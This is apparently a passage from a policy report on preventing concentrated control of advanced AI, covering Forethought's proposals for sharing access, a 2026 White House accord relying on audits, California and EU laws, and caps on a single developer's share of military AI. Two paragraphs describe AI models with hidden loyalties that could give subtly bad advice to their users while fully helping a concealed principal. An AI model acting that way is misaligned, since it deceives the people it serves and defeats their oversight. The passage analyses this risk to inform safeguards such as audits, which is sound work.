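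How widely control of AI should be shared also depends on what the AI can do. Forethought would share skill at planning and strategy widely, because it is mostly useful and becomes dangerous when only one side has it. It would give hacking tools first to people who protect important systems, and would restrict weapons design and have several public bodies supervise it. It would give employees and auditors access to AI that can do AI research, so that an executive cannot secretly use it to build AI systems with loyalties that nobody else can find.

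A developer could let a legislature, an auditor and a rival party's advisers use its model through a monitored interface without giving them the weights, which would avoid creating new copies to steal. But these users would still depend on the developer, which could cut them off. A model with a hidden loyalty could also give them subtly bad advice while fully helping whoever it is loyal to. Independent developers offer stronger protection than shared access to one developer's model, but supervised access is a safer way to add users than sharing weights.

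If a government centralizes development anyway, Forethought recommends dividing control within the project. Several organizations could sell access to its models, while courts, legislative committees and perhaps allied countries oversee its work. Forethought also recommends that no official be able to make major decisions alone.

### Audits without caps

The main American commitment of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, relies on oversight. President Trump published it on 29 September, using his administration's name for AI in general. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

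Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Neither article mentions a limit on any company's share of computing power, customers or government work.

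Audits could help uncover hidden loyalties if auditors can examine the models' training data and internals. But an outside auditor hired by the company it inspects may be reluctant to report problems for fear of losing a client.

Two major laws also set no limit on how much advanced AI one developer can supply. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Both laws may make a breach less likely or easier to discover, but a developer that complies fully could still become a government's only supplier of advanced AI.

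A cap could, for example, bar any developer from supplying more than 40% of the AI in any critical military system. Officials would have to decide what to count, because an AI that plans operations matters more than one that drafts emails. Whenever one developer pulled ahead, the military would want its models most, even though relying on them would then be most dangerous. Officials would therefore face pressure to waive the cap, as bank regulators did when JPMorgan made the cheapest offer for First Republic.
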